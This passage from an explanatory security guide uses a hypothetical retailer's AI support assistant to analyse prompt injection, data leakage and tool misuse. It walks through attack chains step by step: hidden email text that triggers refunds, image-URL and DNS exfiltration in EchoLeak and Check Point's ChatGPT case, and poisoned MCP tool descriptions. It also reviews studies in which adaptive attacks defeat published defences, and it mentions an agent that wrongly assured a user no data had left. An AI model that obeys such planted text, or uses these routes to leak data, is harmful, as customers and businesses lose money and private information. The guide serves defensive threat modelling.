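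2. The retailer's code converts the email to plain text. The white passage now looks like the rest of the message.
3. The code builds the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, some of the returns policy and the email.
4. The model asks for the order record, as it would for any question about a delivery, and the code supplies it.
5. The second request to the model contains the email again, together with a record confirming that the order exists and cost £90. The model may answer the question about the delivery, or it may ask for a refund. The wording, the model version and chance all affect the outcome.
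6. If the model asks for a refund, the code checks that the amount is under £100 and pays.

This case is close to direct injection because the attacker also receives the answer. It counts as indirect because the retailer set the task of handling the mail, and the attacker's text arrived as part of that mail. A clearer example of indirect injection would be a customer forwarding a fraudster's message and asking whether it is genuine.

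Step 2 matters more than it seems to. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise the same web pages in several formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% when the pages kept their HTML, the code that controls their appearance. The HTML allows a model to detect that a passage was hidden. It also makes the input much longer, and a fifth of the HTML trials ended in errors, so part of the difference may come from trials that failed before the model could follow the instruction.

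With the retailer's checks in place, the attack fails at step 6 because the code doesn't offer the refund tool in an email conversation. The code should also reject any call to a tool it hasn't offered, and the rejected call is worth recording. Attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so David C recommends treating failed tool calls as a possible early sign of one.

### Defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text

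The retailer could instead have tried to filter out the email at step 3 or make the model more resistant at step 5. Most published defences take one of these approaches. Developers reported near-perfect results for many of them, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to suit each defence. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

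The researchers' automated attacks all ran in a loop: propose some texts, score how close each came to the goal, and use the best to produce the next batch. One version used the model's internal calculations to guide the search. Another trained a second model to write attacks, rewarding it for progress. A third had a model rewrite the most promising texts over many rounds. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

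The results below are attack success rates, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal.

| How the defence works | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Adds an optimised safety prompt | RPO | – | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
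| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | – | Above 90% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | – | 71% |
| Uses a test hidden from the attacker | MELON | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |
| Uses a test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | – | Bypassed in every case |

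RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaking, and the other ten are for prompt injection. Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's request required, without telling the model to disregard anything. It is hard for a detector to distinguish such text from an ordinary office memo. On a selection of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

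These figures are close to a worst case, because Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a lot of computing power and, for the detectors, showed them the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker like the man with the coffee grinder has neither advantage. They also followed each defence's original test, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences, and they accept that detectors are useful against casual attacks. The results still undermine the near-zero figures in the original papers. The retailer shouldn't accept such a figure from a supplier without asking who attacked the product and how hard they tried.

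Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but they differ on how much. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack of each type against each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The adaptive rate is far below 90%, perhaps because the attackers made fewer attempts. Even so, a defence that stops about three attacks in five is not enough to justify letting a model pay out money unsupervised.

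Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can make more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the maximum allowance. More capable attacking models also succeeded more often, so a defence can become less effective even if nobody changes it. Limiting the number of messages per sender is a worthwhile control for the retailer because it restricts attempts, although an attacker can open more accounts.

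A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method for resisting injection and tests it against a published adaptive attack. The attack made no progress against most combinations of model and defence, but the paper leaves this result out of its claims because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The attack had received no signal to learn from, and a better attacker might have found one.

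*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups, all seeking secrets embedded in the application. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise an undeserved refund, so the result supports checks outside the model only where the owner can specify exactly what must not get through.

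### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

Other defences assume that some hostile text will succeed and limit what it can do. The simplest restricts which abilities one agent can have. Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta because an attacker who can write the content can get the agent to send them the data. He is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate counts as a failure in web security.

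Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and making changes or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

The retailer's assistant has all three. It couldn't serve the public if it accepted text only from trusted people, and it couldn't answer customers' most common question without order records. The remaining option is for staff to approve every refund and email. If one in ten of its 2,000 daily conversations led to a refund or email, staff would have 200 approvals a day, which would take about an hour and forty minutes at thirty seconds each. A shop could spare the time, but the person doing it would soon be clicking "approve" out of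 habit, a weakness Meta acknowledges.

Following the rule doesn't make an agent safe either. Suppose a different assistant reads product reviews and posts replies on the retailer's public social media account, with no access to private data. It has only two of the properties, yet a stranger could use it to announce a false product recall. David C reports another rule, from a discussion between Willison and another developer, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule suits the retailer better because its chat assistant can already reach only the signed-in customer's orders, and its email assistant can reach none.

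Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such limits into an application. In all of them, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can't handle requests the developers didn't foresee |
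| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | It can't choose a next step based on what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that don't fit the permitted answers are lost |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Some tasks can't be divided this way |
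| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any outside text arrives | The program must anticipate everything the task may need |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | The answer can't take account of details in the message |

Most of these leave some room for attack. If an assistant plans to read a calendar and email the day's schedule to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can't add a third action or redirect the email, but it can still change the schedule in the email.

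One of their ten case studies is a support chatbot for a furniture shop. Much like the retailer's assistant, it can look up prices, file returns and cancel orders, but they assume that its document store contains no product reviews. They therefore consider injection through documents unlikely and concentrate on what customers type. The retailer can't make that assumption, and map-reduce is a reasonable way to handle its reviews. A separate model call could read each review and return only a score from one to five and a complaint from a fixed list, such as "leaks" or "noisy". A hostile review could then do little more than misrepresent one product. But the assistant could no longer tell a customer what a particular buyer wrote.

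Email is harder to protect because the untrusted text is itself the request, so a planner that never saw the email would have nothing to plan from. An action selector can work here. The model sorts each email into one of a few groups, and depending on the group, the code sends a link to the returns page or to order tracking, or passes the message to a human. In the worst case, the sender gets the wrong link.

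### How CaMeL works

Researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, the best-known code-then-execute system, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and what its limits are. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant to email her a summary of what buyers think of a kettle.

A privileged model sees her request but none of the reviews. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the reviews, passes them to a second, quarantined model to summarise, and emails her the summary. The quarantined model has no tools, and its output goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads.

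Separating the two models protects the sequence of actions. To protect the details of each action, an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the owner's policies. One policy might block an email if any part of the recipient's address came from a review. A hostile review could then still spoil the summary, but it couldn't redirect it to someone else.

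This security makes the assistant less flexible. It can't follow instructions in a document it reads, even if the customer wants it to. CaMeL also checks its policies only when a tool call is due, so a refusal can stop a long task near its end, after most of the computation is done. Each policy applies to one call at a time, which makes rules about the whole task, such as "close every ticket you open", hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues address both problems by checking the program before it runs, although their method can also reject safe programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python is hard to analyse in advance, which weakens any guarantee about where information flows.

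The retailer has a more basic problem, because CaMeL trusts the user's request. That makes sense for an assistant that manages its owner's inbox, since the owner gains nothing by attacking it, but a shop's customers may well gain from an attack. CaMeL would protect the retailer against hostile reviews but not against a dishonest customer in the chat window. The sign-in check and the £100 ceiling would still apply to that customer.

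None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was of this kind, so their results are not evidence for or against it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the field may be repeating its earlier mistake by trusting CaMeL and similar systems before anyone has attacked them hard enough. It proposes a test in which the attacker knows the policies, tries to forge the labels and tries to talk people into approving bad actions. Until many such tests have been run, the case for these designs rests mainly on how they work. That is a better basis than a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks, but a mistake in a policy could still let an attack through.

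### Injection in real use

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against many commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's MCP server, and the suppliers have fixed most of the reported faults. It is less clear how often criminals use the technique.

The most thorough count comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched for nearly 4,000 typical phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public web archive, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Using two other search services, they brought the total to 15,387.

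Many of these weren't attacks in the usual sense. About four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections came from the sites' own operators. Across the whole collection, the largest group (8,894) was meant to make a visiting AI system produce rubbish. Another 4,093 were instructions to AI systems not to reuse the content, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, but those were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which is a concern for the retailer.

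The researchers also tried 100 of the injections on 13 models, in four page formats. The models obeyed in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. The low rate is mildly reassuring, but most of the injections were crude and weren't aimed at a particular application. The models only had to summarise a page and had no tools to misuse. The search would also have missed unfamiliar wording and most other languages. Common Crawl contains no private email, and an attacker seeking a refund from the retailer would have no reason to publish the attempt on a web page.

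Press reports often cite a 32% increase in attacks. The figure comes from Google, which scanned several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by that much between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish page counts, so the increase could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to influence search results or experiments by individual site owners, and they showed little sophistication.

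AI News (2026) reported the same work with the claim that web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google's scan couldn't have shown that, because it examined stored pages and didn't observe any agent reading one. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling with traps, which is hard to reconcile with eight pages in a million.

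Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, documents more serious attempts. One page advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 injections intended to make an AI ad-review system approve the ad. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy a subscription or delete a database. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, concludes that criminals are using the technique. It also says it knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the ad-review system worked against a system in use.

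There is good evidence that people attempt injection, but little public evidence that criminals profit from it. The retailer could reasonably rate an attack this quarter as fairly unlikely. It shouldn't assume the same for next quarter, because attacks are getting cheaper and the assistant may be able to do more. Gavish (2026) similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a problem to solve once and move on from.

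### Changes that open a new route

Some changes to an application let outside text reach a tool that it couldn't reach before. Lecture slides from UT Austin, drawing on OpenAI, call the two ends of such a route a source and a sink. The retailer should look for changes at both ends and in between:

- Someone adds a source, such as web search, email attachments or customers' questions in the document store.
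- Someone adds a tool or extends an existing one. A tool for changing delivery addresses would create three new paths at once, one from each existing source. Connecting an MCP server can add sources and tools together.
- The supplier's new model accepts images. If the retailer's code already passes attachments along, the upgrade alone opens a cross-modal route.
- The assistant starts to save notes about customers, so text from one conversation can affect a later one.
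- A developer moves the reviews into the system prompt, where the model gives them more weight, or starts converting web pages to plain text.
- A manager stops requiring staff approval for small refunds because it takes too long.

A change that adds neither a source nor a tool may be the easiest to miss. Suppose the retailer merges its chat and email histories so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. When a customer signs in to chat, the model's context now includes her earlier emails, along with anything a fraudster sent by forging her address. Signing in also makes the refund tool available, so the fraudster's text can reach it through her chat, although the table of paths still shows email as cut off from refunds.

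## Data leakage: how information gets out

The retailer's email tool can send only to the address on an order, so a hostile review can't use it to pass a customer's details to a stranger. But information can also leak through the assistant's ordinary answers, which a web browser displays. Suppose the chat window shows pictures so that customers can see products. A review could lead the model to end its answer with a picture whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the customer's postal address. When the browser requested the picture, the attacker's server would log the postal address.

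To look for leaks like this one, a team can list the places where information sits and the exits through which it could leave.

| Place | What the retailer might have there | What an attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The order record and the conversation so far | A way to put text into that conversation, and an exit |
| Retrieval store | The returns policy and reviews, perhaps later staff documents | An account that can ask questions, or a copy of the store |
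| Saved memory | Notes on a customer from earlier chats | A way to put text into any later conversation, and an exit |
| Logs | Copies of whole contexts | A way into the log database |
| System prompt | Refund rules and instructions on tone | A chat window |
| Training data | Nothing, unless the retailer trains a model on its own records | Access to the model, and patience |

| Exit | How information leaves | Who receives it |
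|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | The model writes it in the answer | Whoever is chatting |
| Link or image | The model writes it into a web address | The owner of that address, when someone clicks or the browser loads the image |
| Tool call | The model puts it into an email, a search or a web request | The recipient, or whoever runs the outside service |
| Shared cache | The application reuses stored work for different customers | Another customer |
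| Traffic patterns | The size and timing of encrypted messages hint at their content | Anyone who can watch the network |

Caches save money but can reveal one user's information to another. An application may keep its answer to a common question and give it to the next person who asks something similar. If the retailer's cache kept the first answer to "Where is my order?", the second customer to ask would see where the first customer's parcel was. Model suppliers also cache their calculations for the opening of a prompt, and a reply that starts sooner than usual can reveal that someone recently sent the same opening. To exploit this, an attacker needs an account that shares the cache and a good guess at the text.

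Many chat applications send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece, so an eavesdropper might be able to tell what a conversation is about, although recovering the words is much harder. Sending the pieces in larger groups, or padding them with filler, reduces this leak.

### The main mechanisms

**Retrieval that ignores permissions.** An application usually builds its search index with an account that can read everything. When someone asks a question, the search finds the passages closest in meaning and, unless the code checks permissions, returns them even if that person isn't allowed to read them. Suppose the retailer gives its staff their own assistant and adds the personnel folder to the index for managers. A warehouse worker could then log in with a staff account, innocently ask what a fair pay rise would be,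 and get an answer based on a colleague's salary review.

**Mixing of customers' data.** Moia and colleagues mention a fault in open-source software used by ChatGPT that leaked active users' names, email addresses, payment addresses and card details. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a later flaw in the same product. Agents working for different accounts ran in separate containers (sealed-off workspaces), but the containers shared metadata through an internal service. Check Point Research, a security company's research group, found that this allowed instructions and data to cross between accounts, and OpenAI closed the route. An attacker generally needs an account on the same service to exploit such a fault, but a customer can also see someone else's record by accident.

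**Revealing the system prompt.** Anyone who can chat with the model can ask it to repeat, translate or summarise its instructions, and some of those attempts will work. The retailer should write its system prompt assuming that customers will read it. Refund rules are mildly useful to a fraudster, but leaking a password or an unpublished discount code would do real harm, so neither should be in the prompt.

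**Recovering text from embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that represents the meaning of a passage. Retrieval compares the embedding of the question, *u*, with that of each stored passage, *v*, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Embeddings aren't anonymous, though teams sometimes treat them that way and the numbers look meaningless to a person. An attacker with a copy of them can train a model to guess the original passage, compute the guess's embedding, measure its distance from the stolen one, and correct the guess repeatedly. This can recover short passages almost word for word, while long ones lose detail.

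To recover text from embeddings, an attacker needs the embeddings, which a chat window never shows, and usually access to the model that produced them. Most retrieval stores keep the original text next to its embedding, so a thief can read the text directly. Recovery is most dangerous where a company sends only the embeddings to an outside supplier, or deletes a customer's text but keeps the embeddings. Embeddings need the same access rules and deletion dates as the text.

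**Recall of training data.** Models memorise some of their training data, and Moia and colleagues note that a model trained further on an organisation's own data may later produce personal information or access keys from it. An attacker needs access to the model and many attempts, and can make recall more likely by supplying the start of a passage. It is also hard to tell a memorised phone number from an invented one. The retailer uses a supplier's model without further training, so its exposure depends on whether the contract lets the supplier train on the retailer's conversations. If the retailer trained a model on old support chats, every customer could query that model, and permission checks cannot work inside a model.

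Chat logs can leak without an attack on the language model. OWASP (2025) lists an incident in which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database open to the internet without a password, exposing access keys and more than a million chat records. In another, researchers got into the hiring chatbot used by McDonald's by guessing the password "123456", which exposed the details of up to 64 million applicants. A team focused on prompt injection could easily overlook both weaknesses.

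### EchoLeak, link by link

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email, with no click required. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

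The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. An email about one subject would turn up only for questions on that subject. The researchers showed that swapping or adding characters could cut the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7. In that embedding model, two unrelated topics scored higher than that. Altered copies could therefore cover a wide range of possible questions. The researchers ultimately used a simpler method, a long email that repeated the same instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence.

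When the employee later asked about one of these subjects, the email entered the context alongside internal documents. Its instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in the web address of an image, which the employee's browser then tried to load. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load content, and this would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the browser sent the request to Teams, which forwarded it to the attacker's server.

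| Link in the chain | Why the existing control failed | What would have broken the link |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the context | The injection detector missed it, because it seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI | Leaving outside email out of answers about internal matters |
| The model selects sensitive text | Nothing kept instructions in an outside email from drawing on internal data | Code that tracks where each value came from and blocks the combination |
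| The reply contains an outside address | The link filter missed a less common way of writing links | Removing every outside address, however it is written |
| The browser loads the image | The content security policy allowed the Teams domain | Showing no images in replies |
| Teams contacts the attacker | The service fetched whatever address it received | Allowing only domains that don't fetch other addresses |

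Banning images would still have allowed a weaker version of the attack, in which the employee has to click a link. Permission checks at retrieval would not have stopped any step of the attack, because the employee was allowed to read everything that leaked.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) also match controls to the steps of the attack, using published accounts rather than experiments. They expect labelling outside text as untrusted would keep the model from acting on it. That is optimistic, because the labelling they have in mind is much the same as Spotlighting, which failed against adaptive attacks. Their case for strict limits on what the browser can load is stronger, because the browser enforces those limits whatever the model writes.

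Microsoft finished its repair in May 2025, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Ravia maintains that customers had no setting that could have prevented the attack, so they remained exposed for about four months after the discovery. Aim also sells a product against such attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no case in which the flaw had been used against customers. A retailer that copies severity scores into its threat model should record whose score it used.

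### A leak through address lookups

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes a leak that none of the controls on links and images would have stopped. ChatGPT can run code in a container that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. The container could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names such as example.com into numeric addresses. If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address for a name, the query is forwarded until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, which an attacker who owns the domain can run. Code in the container could therefore split stolen text into fragments, put each one in front of the attacker's domain as if it were part of a name, and look up the address. The attacker collected the fragments from the incoming queries.

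The attack required a victim to paste in a prompt from the web, perhaps one advertised as unlocking paid features, or to open a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built. Check Point Research built one that posed as a doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's assessment, and no request for approval appeared. The user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT answered that it hadn't. That answer was based on the assumption that the container could not send data out, so it was not evidence of what had happened on the network.

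OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem and finished deploying its fix on 20 February 2026. The lesson for anyone who runs model-written code in a container is to test the isolation at the network level, including DNS lookups.

### What the controls can and can't do

To check permissions at retrieval, the application stores with each passage a list of who may read it, takes the user's identity from the sign-in, and discards forbidden passages before the model receives anything. Instructing the model to keep salaries confidential is no substitute for this check. The check works only if the list is accurate and current. If the application copies permissions once a night, someone who loses access at nine in the morning keeps it until the next copy. If a folder is open to everyone by mistake, any worker can get its contents by asking the assistant a question, without having to find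 the folder.

A permission check also fails when the attacker acts through someone who has the right to read the data. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's company search that began when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained instructions where a search term should have been, and Copilot followed them with the employee's full access.

**Restricted outbound addresses.** This is the control that would have stopped most of the leaks described here, and attackers keep finding holes in it because a familiar domain isn't necessarily a safe one. SearchLeak sent its data through Bing, which was on the page's list of permitted domains and would fetch an image from any address. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, collects several more cases:

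- Superhuman, an email application, allowed images from a Google domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which stores data sent to it in a web request, so an attacker's form could collect the contents of private emails.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a short list that included Anthropic's own service. Attackers could supply their own access key and have the agent upload files to their account.
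- Salesforce still listed a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered it and received customers' sales contacts.

Anthropic barred Claude's web-fetching tool from visiting addresses that the model made up, but the tool could follow links on a page it had already fetched. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the model spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. It also revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

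For each permitted domain, a team has to check whether a stranger could read data sent to any service on it. The team should also check traffic that never passes through a user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT's research agent read a hostile email and sent inbox data out from OpenAI's servers. The victim's company could have monitored all its own computers without seeing the leak.

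The retailer's email tool could leak data even though it writes only to the customer. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could similarly email the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison notes that opening such a message loaded outside images, which could leak data to an attacker. The retailer's assistant should therefore send plain text.

**Output filtering.** A filter can look for card numbers, known secrets or outside addresses before a reply reaches the user. Known secrets are easier to catch than sensitive information in general, which may be translated, abbreviated or oddly spaced. A filter can also act too late. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's filter neutralised dangerous formatting once the reply was complete, but the browser displayed the reply as it arrived and had already requested the image. Limiting what the application displays is often simpler than adding more filtering. Amazon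 fixed a leak in its Q assistant by no longer turning addresses into links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

**Less data, kept for less time.** The refund for the cracked kettle required only the order number, the item and the price. If the lookup tool leaves out the customer's phone number and address, no attack on that conversation can reveal them. The drawback is that the assistant can't tell her where her parcel is going, although it could link to a page that does. Short retention limits what a thief finds in the logs, but it doesn't protect data in a live conversation, and it destroys evidence. A reasonable compromise is to delete conversation text after, say, 30 days and keep the record of tool calls for a year, with customers' details removed.

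### Leaks without an attacker

Ordinary use can leak data, as in the examples of the warehouse worker and the shared cache, and defences against prompt injection don't prevent such leaks. If a fault showed one customer another's order once in 10,000 conversations, the retailer's 2,000 conversations a day would produce a leak about every five days, or about 18 a quarter. Many of the customers who saw someone else's order would never report it.

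Accidental and deliberate leaks need different tests. For accidental leaks, a tester can create two customers with distinctive fake orders, ask ordinary questions from both accounts at once and search each account's answers for the other customer's name. This test is easy to automate and requires no skill in attacking models. Deliberate leaks need a tester who looks for ways to extract data and tries another when one is blocked. The past frequency of deliberate leaks is a poor guide to future risk, because an attacker who finds a working method will repeat it and will target the most valuable records first. The threat model should list accidental and deliberate leaks separately, even where one control, such as a permission check, protects against both.

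### Changes that open an exit or bring more data within reach

Some changes give information a new way out:

- The chat window starts to display images, links or other formatting.
- The assistant gains web search, or a container in which to run code.
- Developers switch on streaming, so replies appear before a filter has seen the whole text.
- Someone adds a domain to the permitted list.
- The retailer introduces a cache to cut its bill for model calls.

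Some changes make a leak more damaging without changing how data can get out. An order tool may start to return addresses as well as prices, or a manager may add staff documents to the document store. A developer who raises the number of retrieved passages from three to twenty, hoping for better answers, exposes more text to every injected instruction. New memory features, longer log retention and training on past conversations have a similar effect.

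The retailer can look for these in its own change records, but other companies' changes won't appear there. For example, a permitted domain can expire, or its owner can add a service that fetches outside addresses. Copilot's users have little control over such details. On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported three more methods of stealing data from Copilot, together named ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

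## Tool misuse: what the application can be made to do

Some tool calls only disclose information, while others transfer money, redirect a parcel or delete a record. Tool misuse includes any call that goes beyond what the task needs, even if nobody means harm. The tool usually works as its developers intended, so there may be no bug to fix.

### How a tool call gets its authority

When the retailer's assistant refunds the cracked kettle, the model writes the name of the refund tool and its arguments, here an order number and an amount. The retailer's code checks that it offered this tool in this conversation, that the arguments have the right form and that the signed-in customer owns the order. It then contacts the payment system with a secret key that identifies the retailer. The payment system checks the key and pays. The key doesn't show whether the customer asked for the refund, a review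 prompted it or the model made a mistake.

Tools supplied through MCP work in much the same way, except that another company may run the server. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the exchange. The application asks the server for its list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and argument format. It sends a separate request to run a tool. A proxy, a program placed between the application and the server, can inspect both kinds of request and block a call before it takes effect. No central authority checks that a description matches what the tool does.

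The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification says there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can deny tool calls. In standards documents, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so an application can comply with the protocol and still run every call without a human seeing it.

Even without hostile text, an application can be a confused deputy, which means it uses its own rights for someone who lacks them. If the order-lookup tool connects to the database with an account that can read every order, a customer can type her neighbour's order number and receive the record. The database never receives her identity, so it checks only the tool's account. The retailer's sign-in check prevents this misuse.

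*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by the security company Mandiant on an assistant that managed a business's code repositories. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for their own repository on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The assistant copied sensitive internal code and uploaded it to the testers' account. Every permission check passed, because the assistant was allowed to read the code, the token let it write to the testers' repository, and GitHub was on the list of approved domains. A rule that approved specific GitHub accounts instead of the whole domain would have blocked the upload.

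### Excess function, permission and autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces most damage of this kind to an application that can do more than its job requires. It separates three causes:

| Excess | Example in the retailer's assistant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Function: a tool can do things the application never needs | The developers install a ready-made email package to send replies, and it can also search and delete messages in the support mailbox | A tool that only sends |
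| Permission: the account behind a tool has rights the tool never needs | The order-lookup tool only reads, but its database account can also change and delete orders | A read-only account |
| Autonomy: the application takes a serious step without an independent check | The refund tool pays up to £100 as soon as the model asks | Confirmation by a person for larger sums |

A team has to look for each problem separately, because a read-only database account won't prevent careless refunds, and having a person approve refunds won't reveal that the email package can delete messages.

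Unneeded functions tend to build up unnoticed. OWASP gives the example of a tool that developers tried, replaced with a better one and left available to the model. Open-ended tools are worse, because nobody can list everything they can do. If the retailer gave its assistant a tool that runs any database query, the developers would save some work, but the tool's entry in the threat model would have to cover anything in the database. OWASP recommends narrow tools, such as one that writes a file rather than one that runs any command.

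### Wrong details and harmful combinations

Hostile text can cause harm by changing the arguments of a tool call that the model would have made anyway. For example, a customer reports that her £80 toaster arrived with a dent, for which the returns policy allows £15. A hostile review in the model's context says the shop usually gives full refunds for dents, so the model enters £80. The code confirms that the order is hers and that the amount is under £100, then pays the refund without checking it against the returns policy.

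It would be safer for the model to choose a reason, such as "dented", from a fixed list and for the code to work out the amount. A review can't directly influence an argument that the code fills in. The ceiling should apply to the total refunded on an order, because a ceiling on each call would let five calls of £90 refund a £450 order.

Two tools that are harmless on their own can also do harm together. Suppose the retailer adds one tool that changes a delivery address and another that sends a replacement for a lost parcel. An attacker's text leads the model to change the address and then send a replacement, and a new coffee machine goes to a stranger. Each call is routine and passes its own check. *From Monoliths to Swarms*, a study of attacks on web agents, notes that an attacker can split harmful behaviour so that no single step looks abnormal. The retailer needs a rule that covers both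 tools together, for instance that no replacement goes to an address that changed after the order.

MCP makes these combinations easy to assemble, since users often connect several servers in one session. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog concludes that the risk comes from the session as a whole and not from any one server. A company that vets each server separately will therefore miss some of it. The post also quotes a proposal to label each tool with the parts of the lethal trifecta it supplies (private data, untrusted content or a way to send data out), so that the application can prevent any session from combining all three. This would help only where the labels are accurate, and the supplier of a malicious tool would have a strong incentive to mislabel it.

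### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool's description is part of the context, so it can carry an injected instruction. The attack is called tool poisoning, and it can begin long after someone has approved the tool:

1. The retailer connects its assistant to a delivery company's MCP server to answer questions about parcels. A developer reads the tracking tool's description and approves it.
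2. Two months later, someone breaks into the delivery company's server and adds a sentence that presents a refund as the normal remedy for a late parcel.
3. The retailer's application fetches the tool list again, perhaps because the server has sent a notice that the list changed. It recognises the tool's name and accepts the new text.
4. The text now enters every conversation, alongside the descriptions that the retailer's own developers wrote.
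5. A customer asks about a late parcel, and the model issues a refund with the retailer's own refund tool.

A changed description can cause harm even if the tracking tool works correctly or never runs. The retailer can defend against this by storing a fingerprint (a short code that changes if the text does) of each approved description and argument format. If the fingerprint changes, the tool is switched off until someone has read the new version. This doesn't detect changes to the tool's code, which runs on the delivery company's computers. The tool could start returning false results or keeping copies of customers' data while its description stays the same.

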